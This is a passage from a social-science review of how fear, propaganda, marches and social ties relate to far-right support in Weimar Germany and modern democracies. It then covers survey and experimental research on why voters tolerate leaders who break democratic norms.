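Wang found that Coughlin's broadcasts had larger effects among Catholics, who had reason to trust a priest, and smaller effects in counties where more people could read. Cities with better reception were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, but only after Coughlin became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s.

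Recent German protests suggest that a crowd can also prompt people who already hold extreme views to act on them. *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) found that right-wing protests on days with pleasant weather drew larger crowds and raised the probability of hate crimes by 8.6 percentage points. Known extremists with previous offences committed most of these crimes.

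### Neighbours and clubs

People who missed the Hamburg marches could still hear about them from someone who had been there. Few records show who knew whom in 1932, so Caprettini and colleagues used the Spanish flu of 1918, which also spread through personal contact. They matched about 3,000 death records to polling areas and checked which areas had their deaths at the same time. If deaths in an area rose and fell with deaths along the later route of the marches, its residents probably had more contact with people there. The measure is roughly:

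social tie to the route = match with flu deaths on the route − match with flu deaths elsewhere

Areas with closer ties to the route moved further towards the Nazis after the marches, even when they were some distance from it. By November, this indirect effect was about 70% larger than in July and roughly as important as living near the route.

The indirect effect is less certain than the direct one. Areas with matching flu deaths also tended to have similar residents, who might have moved towards the Nazis at the same time without talking to each other. The researchers made this problem worse by giving more weight to ties with areas where the Nazis had gained most. However, they got similar results without the weighting.

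Studies of party membership also suggest that personal contact helped the Nazi party recruit. *Bowling for Fascism*, by Satyanath and colleagues, counted 22,127 clubs and associations in the 1920s directories of 229 towns, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and rabbit breeders' societies but excluding political and religious groups. Between 1925 and January 1933, the rate at which people joined the party was 27% higher in towns with an above-average number of clubs per person than in the other towns.

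Personal ties helped the Nazis win people over. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow club members. Another man had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a "calm, quiet person" he respected at work was one of their local leaders. A speech or a poster could hardly have changed his mind in the same way.

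Satyanath and colleagues trace the clubs back to the liberal revolution of 1848, when Germans won more freedom to form them. Towns that sent delegates to that year's democratic congresses still had more clubs in the 1920s. Because those delegates were on the left, the researchers argue that towns with many clubs are unlikely to have been more nationalist, or more sympathetic to ideas like Hitler's, to begin with.

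Clubs helped the Nazis mainly in the less stable German states. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the states' stability by how long the same government or party had stayed in office and how long parties loyal to the republic had governed. In the less stable states, towns with one standard deviation more clubs had Nazi Party joining rates 0.44 standard deviations higher. In Prussia, which had a stable government until July 1932, the figure was 0.14, which could be due to chance. In the other stable states, it was almost exactly zero.

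Satyanath and colleagues suggest that people in stable states had more reason to trust democracy, so a Nazi who belonged to a choir was less able to persuade its other members. Policing may also have made a difference. Prussia banned party uniforms, prohibited many Nazi and Communist demonstrations and kept Hitler from speaking there until late 1928. The comparison cannot separate the effects of trust and policing, and it covers only a few states.

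### Why speeches look weaker than radio and marches

The studies seem to disagree, since Hitler's speeches had almost no effect while an hour of marching did have an effect. Part of the disagreement comes from the different distances over which they measured exposure. The effect in Hamburg was one percentage point among people who lived within 200 metres of the route. An effect of that size on the streets around a speech would almost vanish in a study that counted everyone within 10 kilometres as exposed. Selb and Munzert's most detailed data, for 1930, show that the Nazis did slightly better close to the venue and that this advantage faded with distance.

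The audiences also differed. People had to choose to attend a Hitler rally, and many who did must already have liked him. Marches passed the homes of people who had not asked to see them. Radio also reached people with no interest in politics, because most of them had bought a set for music and sport.

Control over who could speak on air probably explains why radio had larger effects. When Nazis, Communists and Social Democrats all held meetings and put up posters, one more speech added little, and opponents could answer it the next day. Parties kept off the radio could not answer a broadcast in the same way. These were the Nazis and Communists in 1930, and every party except the Nazis and the DNVP in February 1933. Hitler's speeches clearly helped him in only one election, when his main opponent did not go out to campaign. Coughlin is a partial exception, since he could not keep his opponents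 off the air and Roosevelt was an excellent broadcaster, but nobody could interrupt Coughlin during his own programme.

Selb and Munzert measured only what a visit added to everything else the party was doing in the area, so they could also have missed some kinds of influence entirely. If Hitler's fame won votes all over Germany, or his speeches mainly raised money and encouraged members who then recruited their neighbours, the places he visited might have voted no differently from the rest. The results are good evidence against the idea that he could win over a town by speaking in it, but they do not show that the party would have done as well without him.

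### No direct evidence on fear

All these researchers measured who was likely to have seen or heard propaganda and what people then did, such as voting, joining a party or writing to a newspaper. None of them measured what the audience felt, so the results cannot show that fear made the propaganda work.

Adena and colleagues came closest to testing whether anxiety made propaganda more effective. They assumed that an economic crisis would make people more anxious in districts with very unequal landholdings. They found that Nazi radio had about twice its average effect on deportations and letters where inequality was one standard deviation above average. But their land ownership figures date from 1895, and people in unequal districts could just as well have been angry as anxious.

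The marches are equally hard to interpret. Caprettini and colleagues suggest that they appealed to an anxious middle class tired of disorder. But a young woman who saw a Nazi torchlight march remembered "a burning desire to belong to these people", which is closer to Fritzsche's account of hope and belonging than to an explanation based on fear.

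## Experiments and surveys on fear, anger and authoritarian support

No survey recorded how frightened or angry German voters were in 1932, but researchers in France asked about both emotions in the weeks after the terrorist attacks of 2015. Their results are the best-known evidence against the idea that fear drives people to the far right. The results are disputed because the same data can show fear either helping or hurting the far right, depending on how the statistical analysis treats anger.

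### France after the 2015 attacks

On 13 November 2015, Islamist gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The far-right Front National, then led by Marine Le Pen, came first in the opening round of France's regional elections that December.

The main survey interviewed 24,369 people between 20 and 29 November. About two months later, 20,460 of them took part again and reported how they had voted. Marcus and colleagues expected anger to strengthen voters' habits and fear to weaken them. They built a fear scale from respondents' ratings of how anxious, fearful and frightened they felt when they thought about the attacks, and an anger scale from ratings of how much anger, hatred, bitterness and resentment they felt. On average, respondents reported a lot of both fear and anger.

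*Fear, Anger, and Voting for the Far Right*, by Vasilopoulos, Marcus and colleagues, is the main article on this survey. It finds that more frightened people were less likely to vote for the Front National than others who were just as angry, and that anger had the opposite effect among people who were equally frightened. Both effects were strongest among voters who already placed themselves on the far right.

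The result also held for authoritarians as defined by Stenner's measure, which asks which qualities matter most in a child. Anger made people who valued obedience and good manners more likely to vote for the party, while fear made them less likely to. Fear also reduced support among people at the other end of the scale. There is little evidence that it made up for these losses by weakening other voters' loyalties.

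Two smaller surveys gave less clear-cut results. In the Paris region and Provence, at the 2014 European election, anger about the economy was associated with a higher Front National vote among far-right respondents, but fear had no significant effect on anyone's vote. In the other survey, the same 1,524 people answered questions before the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and again three weeks after it. They were asked whether France should restore the death penalty, had too many immigrants, needed a strong leader free of elections and parliament, or should let the army run the country.

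Anger pushed people on the right further towards authoritarian answers. Fear had no effect on the right but moved people on the left in the same direction. Marcus and colleagues explain that the Socialist government was proposing stricter security at the time, so its frightened supporters were reconsidering their views and following its lead. That fits their theory, but fear still made some people more authoritarian. The researchers added the four answers together, so it is unclear whether frightened socialists had become more supportive of the death penalty or of military rule, a difference that matters a great deal for democracy.

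The anger scale is also open to question. Respondents who say that the attacks fill them with hatred and resentment may be describing what they already thought of Muslims, which would make the link with far-right voting less surprising. Marcus and colleagues reply that people in dozens of studies have used "anger" and "hatred" almost interchangeably. That shows that the answers go together, but both could still reflect older prejudices.

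### Does fear work through anger?

Jost (2019), in *Anger and Authoritarianism Mediate the Effects of Fear on Support*, argued that the French team had misread its own data. He is a psychologist whose reviews of earlier research link threat to conservatism. He asked the team for an analysis that did not hold anger constant, and in that analysis frightened people were more likely to vote for the Front National.

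Jost's explanation is mediation, which means that one thing affects another by way of a third. The two sides picture the process differently:

- Jost: attack → fear → anger → vote for the Front National
- Marcus and colleagues: attack → fear → fewer votes for the Front National, and separately, attack → anger → more votes

If fear produces anger, its total effect has two parts:

total effect of fear = direct effect + (effect of fear on anger × effect of anger on the vote)

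Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of fear adds 0.6 points of anger, and each point of anger raises the chance of voting for the Front National by 3 percentage points. Suppose also that, among equally angry people, each extra point of fear lowers that chance by 1 percentage point. The total effect of one extra point of fear is then −1 + (0.6 × 3), or +0.8 percentage points. The French team would report the −1 and Jost the +0.8, and both figures would be correct.

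The right estimate of fear's effect depends on whether fear leads to anger. If it does, holding anger constant hides most of fear's effect. If the attack produced the two emotions separately, leaving anger out of the analysis wrongly attributes some of anger's effect on votes to fear. The correlation between the two emotions in the 2014 survey was 0.63, high enough that controlling for anger could reverse a result.

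The survey doesn't show which emotion came first, because people rated both at the same sitting, at least a week after the attacks. Anger might produce fear. In the simplest statistical models, all three arrangements fit the observed correlations equally well, so a larger survey would measure those correlations more precisely but still wouldn't show which arrangement is right. Interviewing people repeatedly would help if one emotion took weeks to lead to the other, but this may happen in less than a second.

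Vasilopoulos, Marcus and colleagues (2019), in *Anger Mediates the Effects of Fear on Support for the Far Right*, replied to Jost by defending their model and suggesting ways to settle the matter empirically. The core of the defence, which Marcus and colleagues state elsewhere, is that researchers may leave anger out only if fear and anger are unrelated, or if somebody has shown that one comes before the other. This is a reasonable answer to Jost, but it applies to their own model too, since a negative effect of fear with anger held constant is fear's whole effect only if fear does not cause anger.

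*How Fear and Anger Impact Democracy*, a Social Science Research Council essay by a member of the French team, acknowledges that fear, considered on its own, is associated with voting for the far right. It also reports that the pattern in the 2017 presidential election was almost the same as in 2015, although the 2017 questions asked how people felt about "France today".

Jost's other mediator, authoritarianism, is less convincing. The survey measured it with Stenner's child-rearing questions, and an attack two weeks earlier probably changed such a lasting disposition very little. It seems at least as likely that authoritarian people were more frightened to begin with.

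The two sides agree that anger is closely tied to voting for the far right. They disagree about whether frightening people is an effective way to make them angry, which would matter to a propagandist.

### Evidence from other elections

Other European research also links support for radical parties more to anger than to fear. According to *Study suggests anger drives voters to turn to far right parties* (2022), support for the radical right in Europe rose with anger about immigration but not with anxiety about it. The effect of anger was strongest among people with the least trust in political institutions. *The Angry Voter*, by Jacobs, Close and Pilet, found that in Belgium anger went with voting for radical parties on both the left and the right, even among people with similar political views. Fear was no more common among those parties' voters than among other voters. Anger therefore seems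 to help outsider parties in general, and it doesn't explain why someone picks a nationalist party over a communist one.

Newer work has found a larger role for fear. Veit, Hirsch and colleagues argue in *Submission or Rebellion?* that anxiety has two opposing effects on support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party. It increases support by making people more hostile to elites, but reduces it by making them more inclined to obey authority. Because these effects partly cancel out, a study that looked only at the overall relationship could find almost no link between anxiety and AfD support.

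Veit and colleagues surveyed 1,879 Germans during the pandemic, in December 2020 according to PsyPost's *Untangling the complex relationship between anxiety and right-wing populism*. The authorities whom anxious people could obey at the time were Angela Merkel's government and the state health agencies. If a party like the AfD were in office, obedience might help it instead. The study did not test this, but it would help explain how frightened people could avoid a movement in opposition and still obey it once it governs. Although the study includes an experiment, its path analysis has the same problem with causal order as the French surveys.

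A Spanish panel is better at following change. In *Sad, angry, anxious voters*, Galais and Ruiz Hernández compared each person's answers across nine waves of interviews between 2014 and 2023, when the far-right party Vox grew from nothing into Spain's third-largest party. Anger about the economy made people more likely to consider voting for Vox, but so did sadness, which Jost and the French team hardly discuss in their argument.

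The pattern reversed for public health, where anxiety made people more likely to consider Vox and anger made them less likely. Perhaps angry people had already decided whom to blame for the state of hospitals and which party would fix it, while anxious people had not yet made up their minds. If so, the Spanish results support the theory that fear weakens political habits but contradict the hope that this keeps people away from the far right.

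The Loop's *The anxious voter* reports a much stronger link, based on European surveys from 2004 to 2018. People who scored higher on an index of existential anxiety were more likely to vote for right-wing populists. But half of this index measures whether people trust political elites to keep them safe. Distrust of elites is close to the definition of populism, so much of the link may come from how the researchers built the index.

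Elections also change how voters feel. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Do elections affect political anger?* (2026) reports that far-right voters in Austria were less angry after their party had done well, while many mainstream voters became angrier. Some of the anger that surveys find among far-right voters may therefore come from losing.

### Experiments that change the mood

*System Justification and Affective Responses to Terrorism* points out that the same attack frightens some people and angers others, though researchers know much less about why. The two groups may differ in other ways that also affect their votes. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing whose mood to change.

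PsyPost's *Experimentally induced anger sways political preferences toward dominant-looking leaders, study finds* describes a series of experiments. In the first, 194 people chose between pairs of faces as their leader, and those whom the researchers had made angry leaned towards the more dominant-looking faces. *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) mentions an experiment on faces in 25 countries in which imagining a war had a similar effect. War can arouse both fear and anger, so that result does not show which emotion was responsible. Preferring a dominant-looking leader is also very different from voting to abolish parliament.

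Two American experiments used videos to arouse positive or negative emotions. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025) reports that negative emotions increased support for trade barriers and immigration limits, but also for redistribution and climate policies. They did not strengthen populist attitudes. Negative emotions seem to have made people want more government action on a wide range of issues.

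Fear of disease has helped the authoritarian right even less. A year and a half into the pandemic, researchers in Hungary and Romania reminded people of their fears about COVID-19. The reminder made them more worried and afraid, but not more authoritarian, nationalist or hostile to outsiders. *The role of the COVID-19 impersonal threat* found, without an experiment, almost no correlation between anxiety about the disease and either nationalism (0.02) or right-wing authoritarianism (0.03).

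A virus is a poor test of Stenner's theory, however, because it does not suggest that a society has lost its shared values. In her own experiments, described in *The Authoritarian Dynamic*, people read invented news reports. Some reports were reassuring, while others described a public that no longer agreed on anything or leaders who did not deserve respect. People's child-rearing values predicted their intolerance more strongly after the troubling reports than after the reassuring ones, as her theory requires.

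*Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) cites an experiment in which white Americans became more conservative after reading that whites would be a minority by 2042. New Zealand students also became more conservative after reading about a future of economic decline and violent crime. But people who read about climate change or corporate misconduct became more liberal. The direction apparently depends on which political side people think can deal with the danger. Stenner's theory is about which people shift, but these experiments mostly report average shifts.

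### What real dangers did to opinions

Cassario and Brandt tested whether real dangers have the same effect as alarming articles. Earlier reviews had found correlations of 0.07 to 0.28 between threat and conservatism, but mostly in small samples of students questioned once. Cassario and Brandt followed 11,189 people in the Netherlands over 14 survey waves between 2007 and 2023 to see whether their views changed with the national unemployment, immigration and homicide rates, and with the pandemic.

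With four threats and 11 measures of ideology, they had 44 possible shifts:

| Result | Number of the 44 | Average size on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| More conservative | 21 | 0.03 |
| More liberal | 9 | 0.02 |
| No significant change | 14 | – |

Immigration produced the largest shift in each direction. When immigration rose, Dutch people became less supportive of trade unions but more supportive of mothers having jobs. In a US comparison of 9,040 people in 2012 and 2016, those in states with more violent crime, unemployment or racial diversity were not reliably more conservative than those in other states.

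Personality made little difference to how people reacted to threat. One theory predicts that conscientious people who dislike novelty will react most strongly, but only 6 of the 88 Dutch tests supported it. Another predicts that open-minded people will move right because threat unsettles their view of the world, and 5 of 44 tests supported it.

These results count more against the simple idea that hard times make people conservative, which Cassario and Brandt trace back to Fromm among others, than against Stenner's theory. The research did not use her child-rearing questions, and unemployment and homicide are not the kind of threat she has in mind. The Dutch figures are also limited because everyone in the country faced the same unemployment rate in a given year. The study therefore has thousands of people but only about 14 readings of each danger, and anything else that changed in those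 years could also have moved opinion.

The French survey after the Paris attacks is a closer test of Stenner's theory because it used her measure of authoritarianism. In the formula for her theory, d is the extra effect of threat on people with the authoritarian predisposition. It was positive for anger, but the evidence suggests it was negative for fear. These results support her theory, since normative threat, as Stenner describes it, is closer to anger than to fear.

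Most surveys cannot make this distinction. *Differentiating threat perception worry and issue salience* (2025) asked 1,863 Dutch people how threatening and how worrying 12 social problems were, and found that the two questions measure the same thing. A survey that asks about "threat" therefore mostly measures worry.

### Are conservatives more easily frightened?

A separate line of research suggested that the right attracts people whose bodies react more strongly to threats. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues published *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* in *Science*. They measured how much 46 people in Nebraska sweated when shown frightening pictures, such as a large spider on someone's face, and how hard they blinked at a sudden noise. Those with stronger reactions tended to favour military spending and the death penalty, while those with weaker reactions tended to favour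 foreign aid and gun control.

The study became famous, and it fit the idea that fear naturally drives right-wing politics. Twelve years later, Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated it with 202 people, having first published their analysis plan. They also ran similar tests on another 352 Americans and 81 people in the Netherlands. They summarized the result in their title, *Conservatives and Liberals Have Similar Physiological Responses to Threats* (2020). Cassario and Brandt list it among several failures to confirm predictions from this line of research.

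The original study had only 46 participants, so a few conservatives who startled unusually easily could have produced its result. The failed replication removes the best-known biological reason to think that frightening people helps the right more than the left. Conservatives and liberals could still differ in how much they worry about some things, such as crime, since worrying about crime is different from sweating at a picture of a spider.

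### Which threat, and in which country

Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, used the World Values Survey, which put the same questions to 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories between 2010 and 2014. They compared six kinds of threat with five measures of political belief. Of the 30 possible links, six were with right-wing beliefs, nine with left-wing beliefs and 15 with neither:

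| Threat | More right-wing on | More left-wing on |
|---|---|---|
| War, civil war or terrorism | Abortion and homosexuality; giving men and natives priority for jobs; overall position | State ownership |
| Crime in the neighbourhood | – | Inequality; overall position |
| Police interference and racism | – | Abortion and homosexuality; job priority |
| Unemployment or unaffordable schooling | – | Inequality; abortion and homosexuality |
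| Going without food, medicine or cash | Abortion and homosexuality; job priority | Inequality; state ownership |
| Government surveillance | State ownership | – |

The only worry fairly consistently associated with right-wing views was about war and terrorism, and much of the earlier research had been about terrorism. Economic worries were mostly associated with left-wing views on inequality. PsyPost's *People with anxious tendencies are more likely to support left-wing economic policy* reports a similar pattern in four large surveys. The unemployed Germans who voted Communist or Social Democrat in 1932 also fit this pattern.

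Even the link between worry about violence and political leaning varied by country. In the United States, the most worried people placed themselves further right than the least worried, by 13% of the left-right scale. In Kazakhstan, they placed themselves further left, by 10% of the scale. About three quarters of the data in an influential review of threat and conservatism came from the United States, so researchers could easily have mistaken an American pattern for a universal one. Brandt and colleagues tested 26 national characteristics, from corruption to climate, but few helped explain the differences between countries.

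*Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), by the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway, also used the World Values Survey, but it measured support for authoritarian rule rather than right-wing views. Among 84,677 respondents, threatened people were more willing to accept a strongman, military rule or government by experts without public input. This was true on the left and the right and in every region of the world, although the link was stronger on the right and in rich Western democracies.

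The two studies are consistent if danger makes people want someone to take charge, while their country and existing politics determine whom they want. This is the strongest survey evidence for the claim about mass fear. It applies more naturally to democratic backsliding than to a fascist movement, because people who would tolerate a leader without a parliament have not necessarily joined such a movement.

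It is also only a correlation. As Dolan notes, people who already favour authoritarian government may be more likely to see the world as threatening. Farkhari, Scharbert and colleagues treat authoritarianism as a predictor of whether people find minorities threatening. Conway's index also counts voter intimidation and biased media as threats. Someone who reports these may have given up on elections because they are rigged, which is more a judgment about the government than a reaction to fear.

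### Fear and dissent in Zimbabwe

Lauren Young's *The Psychology of State Repression* (2019) reports an experiment on fear and dictatorship with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party had used violence against its opponents for years. Young randomly assigned some of them to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and the others to a neutral one.

The frightened group was much less willing to dissent, both in their answers to hypothetical questions and in a real choice they made during the study. Fear also made them more pessimistic about the prospects and dangers of dissent, and less willing to take risks in general. The exercise gave them no new information about the government, so their pessimism came from their mood.

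This is direct evidence for the claim about intimidation, and it is better than most evidence on the other claims because Young chose at random which participants to make afraid. It also explains how a government can keep a whole district of opponents at home with only a few beatings, if each opponent overestimates the danger.

The results also help explain the German election of March 1933, when most opponents of the Nazis still voted for their old parties while those parties' meetings and newspapers disappeared. Fear should mostly deter people from acts that others can see, such as going to a meeting, and voting was secret, at least officially. An opposition needs those visible acts between elections.

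In both France and Zimbabwe, fear seems to have made people cautious. *United or Divided?*, a study of Israelis in late 2023, cites earlier findings that fear, unlike anger, makes people avoid risk and reduces support for military action. Fear could therefore make people less likely to support a fascist party when it is new to politics, but also less likely to oppose it once it controls the police. No study has followed the same people through both stages, so this remains a guess.

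### From a mood to a movement

These findings weaken the claim that fear by itself recruits people to the far right, but support the claim that fear silences opponents. They have little bearing on fear among elites, because the participants were ordinary citizens and students, not landowners or ministers. The researchers also didn't ask whether people feared what the other party would do with power, although Conway suspects people become more authoritarian when their opponents hold office.

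Moods induced in a laboratory are weaker and briefer than political terror. No ethics committee would let a researcher frighten people as badly as the SA did, and the effect of a short exercise may fade within hours. The experiments therefore probably underestimate the effect of intimidation, since even mild fear discouraged dissent in Zimbabwe. It is harder to predict how stronger fear would affect recruitment, because it might turn into anger more often or it might make people hide.

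Experiments also leave out the social pressure and propaganda that surround a movement. Frightened participants sit alone at a screen and then answer questions, whereas a frightened shopkeeper in 1931 had neighbours who had joined the party, read in his newspaper whom to blame and saw a march pass his window. Marcus and colleagues accept that anxious voters may well move to the right if the right makes the more persuasive case. Fear may therefore have no fixed effect for an experiment to find, because its effect depends on who reaches frightened people first and what they offer.

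Blame is probably the most important thing missing from these experiments. Two big banks failed in 1931, and the Nazis gained noticeably only from the failure they had blamed on a Jewish banker. A more telling experiment would frighten two groups equally and give only one of them a culprit. If Jost is right that fear leads to anger by itself, both groups should move towards the far right. If only the group given a culprit moved, it would mean that fear leads people to vote for the far right only when propagandists give them someone to blame.

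## Why voters tolerate leaders who weaken democracy

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. Yet elected leaders who weaken the courts or make elections less fair usually keep most of their voters. One possible reason is that these voters fear what their opponents would do with power. To test this, researchers need to know how much people will give up for democracy.

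### Choosing between invented candidates

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) gave 1,691 American voters 16 choices each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly assigned each candidate's age, race, job, party and policies. In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party, while the opponent had done something harmless, such as sitting on a scheduling committee.

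Graham and Svolik assume that voters weigh a breach of democratic rules against everything else they want. For a single policy, such as income tax, their model is:

value of a candidate = −(weight of the policy × squared distance from the voter's own view) − (weight of democracy × breach)

Here breach is 1 for a candidate who has broken a democratic rule and 0 for one who has not. Suppose that views on tax run from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, the policy has a weight of 1 and democracy has a weight of 0.2. A Republican at 0.8 wants the governor to ignore the courts, and a Democrat at 0.3 does not:

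| Voter | Value of the Republican | Value of the Democrat | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, at 0.6 | −0.04 − 0.20 = −0.24 | −0.09 | Democrat |
| Conservative, at 0.9 | −0.01 − 0.20 = −0.21 | −0.36 | Republican |

Both voters object to the breach equally, and both would have voted Republican without it. Only the moderate switches, because the conservative has more to lose from a Democratic victory. With these numbers, every voter between 0.55 and 0.75 switches. If the candidates move apart, to 0.95 and 0.15, only those between 0.55 and 0.675 switch, so fewer people punish the breach even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

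In the experiment, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%. A drop that large would lose most elections, but many of the hypothetical contests were unrealistic, with two candidates from the same party or a Republican to the left of a Democrat. In the contests that looked most like real ones, the candidate lost only 3.5 percentage points. If those votes go to the opponent, the candidate's lead shrinks by about 7 points, and only about 5% of US House seats were won by a margin that small in 2016.

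Party loyalty explains much of this tolerance. In contests between the parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had broken a rule. That share fell to 54.8% when their own candidate had broken one, a loss of about 13% of those supporters. Voters punished their own party's breaches only about half as severely as the other party's.

One to three weeks before the experiment, the same people had rated a list of political practices. The vast majority recognised the ones in the experiment as undemocratic, so ignorance cannot explain these results.

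A real election in Montana gave a similar result. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in a 2017 special election for the US House, assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Most voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted on election day. The assault lowered Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 points, but he still won. He lost support in politically mixed precincts and hardly any in strongly Republican ones. However, an assault committed in a fit of temper is not quite an attack on press freedom, and the data cover only 87 precincts.

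The invented contests may also exaggerate the conflict between party and democracy. Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that people were less willing to trade democracy away when several races appeared on the ballot, as they usually do in the United States. A Republican voter can then reject one undemocratic Republican candidate and still vote for the party's other candidates.

### When accepting a breach is rational

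The candidate experiments show what voters do but not why. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (2023), by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, offers an explanation based on a formal model in which a government makes itself harder to vote out, step by step. Citizens can see this happening but may accept it if they much prefer the government to the alternative.

A simplified version of this reasoning, for one voter and one breach, goes as follows:

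1. The breach raises her party's chance of winning the next election by some amount, g.
2. It costs her C, because her own party will be harder to remove if it governs badly and because she values fair rules.
3. A victory by the other party would cost her S.
4. She accepts the breach if g × S is greater than C.

Fear of opponents can be added by splitting S into two parts:

S = P + (f × L)

P is what she loses if the other party governs for one ordinary term. L is the further loss if that party then rigs the rules to stay in power, and f is how likely she thinks this is. Suppose that g is 0.1, C is 8, P is 40 and L is 100:

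| Her estimate of f | S | g × S | Accepts the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | No |
| 0.2 | 60 | 6 | No |
| 0.7 | 110 | 11 | Yes |

Her policies and her attachment to democracy are the same in every row, and only her expectation of the other side changes. At 0.7, she helps to weaken democracy because she thinks she is protecting it.

Other motives can produce the same vote. Strong policy preferences raise P, and so does dislike of the other party, because seeing it win is painful. A voter who has not heard about the breach, or does not regard it as one, acts as if C were close to zero. Graham and Svolik's experiment can largely rule out ignorance, but it cannot distinguish fear from dislike or policy preferences.

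A voter who follows this rule may still be making a mistake. If her party weakens the courts and then loses, the other party inherits weak courts. C should include that risk, but frightened voters may well leave it out.

### Expecting the other side to cheat first

In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley and colleagues (2023) tested whether fear matters. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, they asked Democrats and Republicans whether they would support their own party in breaking seven democratic norms, and what they thought supporters of the other party would do. The norms included obeying court rulings and not closing polling stations in towns that favour the other side.

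In *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, Druckman (2022) reports that the average partisan thought opponents would probably or definitely break more than five of the seven norms. The true figure was about 1.35. As shares of seven, these numbers are close to the 0.7 and 0.2 in the example above. In *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) found the same mutual suspicion among 2,200 Americans. Participants valued free elections and other features of democracy but severely underestimated how much the other party's supporters valued them.

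The more people expected their opponents to break the rules, the more willing they were to break them too. This held after Braley and colleagues adjusted for dislike of the other party, strength of party identity, extreme policy views and ethnic hostility. But people who are willing to break the rules may assume that others are too, so the survey alone cannot show that the fear came first.

In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues asked about each norm in turn and then told a randomly chosen group how the other side had really answered. That group became less willing to break the norms themselves (by about 25%, according to Druckman) and to vote for candidates who did. They also felt warmer towards the other side.

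Braley and colleagues call the underlying problem a "subversion dilemma". *Toward building deliberative digital media* explains the name by comparing the problem to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country arms out of fear, its neighbour arms in response, and they may end up in a war neither wanted.

They also compare it to a prisoners' dilemma, but the results fit better with an older account by the political scientist Barry Weingast, which Druckman uses. Weingast treated the defence of democracy as a coordination game, in which each group will restrain its own leaders if it expects the other group to do the same. Mutual restraint and mutual cheating can then both last, and which one a country gets depends on what each group believes about the other. In a prisoners' dilemma, reassurance should make no difference, because each player does better by cheating whatever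 the other does.

### How long reassurance lasts

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu) is the largest test of these corrections. It tested 25 short online treatments, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 American partisans. The correction by Braley and colleagues reduced support for undemocratic practices the most, by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support averaged 26.5 without treatment, so it fell by about a fifth.

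Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again. Among the retested treatments that had reduced support for undemocratic practices, only about 7% of the original effect remained. The effect on willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates lasted longer, with 42% remaining. This willingness is arguably the more important measure because elections depend on it.

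Voters who hear reassuring messages also hear from politicians who benefit from suspicion. Druckman gave 1,384 partisans similar corrections, but also told some of them that polls are unreliable or gave them a less flattering picture of the other party. When people heard these competing messages, the corrections no longer worked reliably. He concludes that correcting beliefs is not a robust way to protect democracy, which seems right for a single message.

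Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are more sceptical. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, correcting these misperceptions had no consistent effect on support for undemocratic practices. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from earlier work and judged the evidence weak. When they followed 9,810 people over time, beliefs about the other party changed so much that a month's ordinary variation would probably outweigh the effect of any correction. They infer that these beliefs are too weakly held to be an important cause of hostility.

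That inference goes too far, because some of the variation must come from people answering vague survey questions carelessly, and even a weak belief can affect a vote if a party keeps reinforcing it throughout the campaign. Since 2016, Donald Trump has accused Democrats of trying to steal elections. But Dias and colleagues are right that the beliefs are less stable than one would expect a deep fear to be.

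The original result does hold up outside the United States. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany, which has several major parties, so it is less obvious which one a voter regards as the enemy. The correction lowered willingness to break democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which is slightly more than in the American study. The immediate effect therefore seems real, at least for this version of the correction, but there are doubts about whether it lasts once people return to ordinary politics.

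### Dislike and different ideas of democracy

Reducing voters' dislike of the other party does not reliably make them less supportive of undemocratic practices. Of the 25 treatments that Voelkel and colleagues tested, 23 reduced dislike of the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. The treatments' effects varied enough for the researchers to test the common assumption that voters excuse breaches because they hate the other party. If that were true, the treatments that reduced dislike the most should also have reduced support for undemocratic practices the most. Specialists whom the researchers surveyed expected a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the two effects, but it was only 0.25.

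Dislike mattered more to voting. The same correlation was 0.56 when the outcome was support for undemocratic candidates. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that people can condemn what their leader does and still vote for him, because deserting him would help a party they can't stand.

Fear of losing the next election also seems to be different from fear of what the winner would do. In one treatment, people were told that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to do so. Their support for undemocratic practices rose slightly, even though the message should have reassured them. In the model's terms, people who expect to win may expect to face fewer consequences for such practices.

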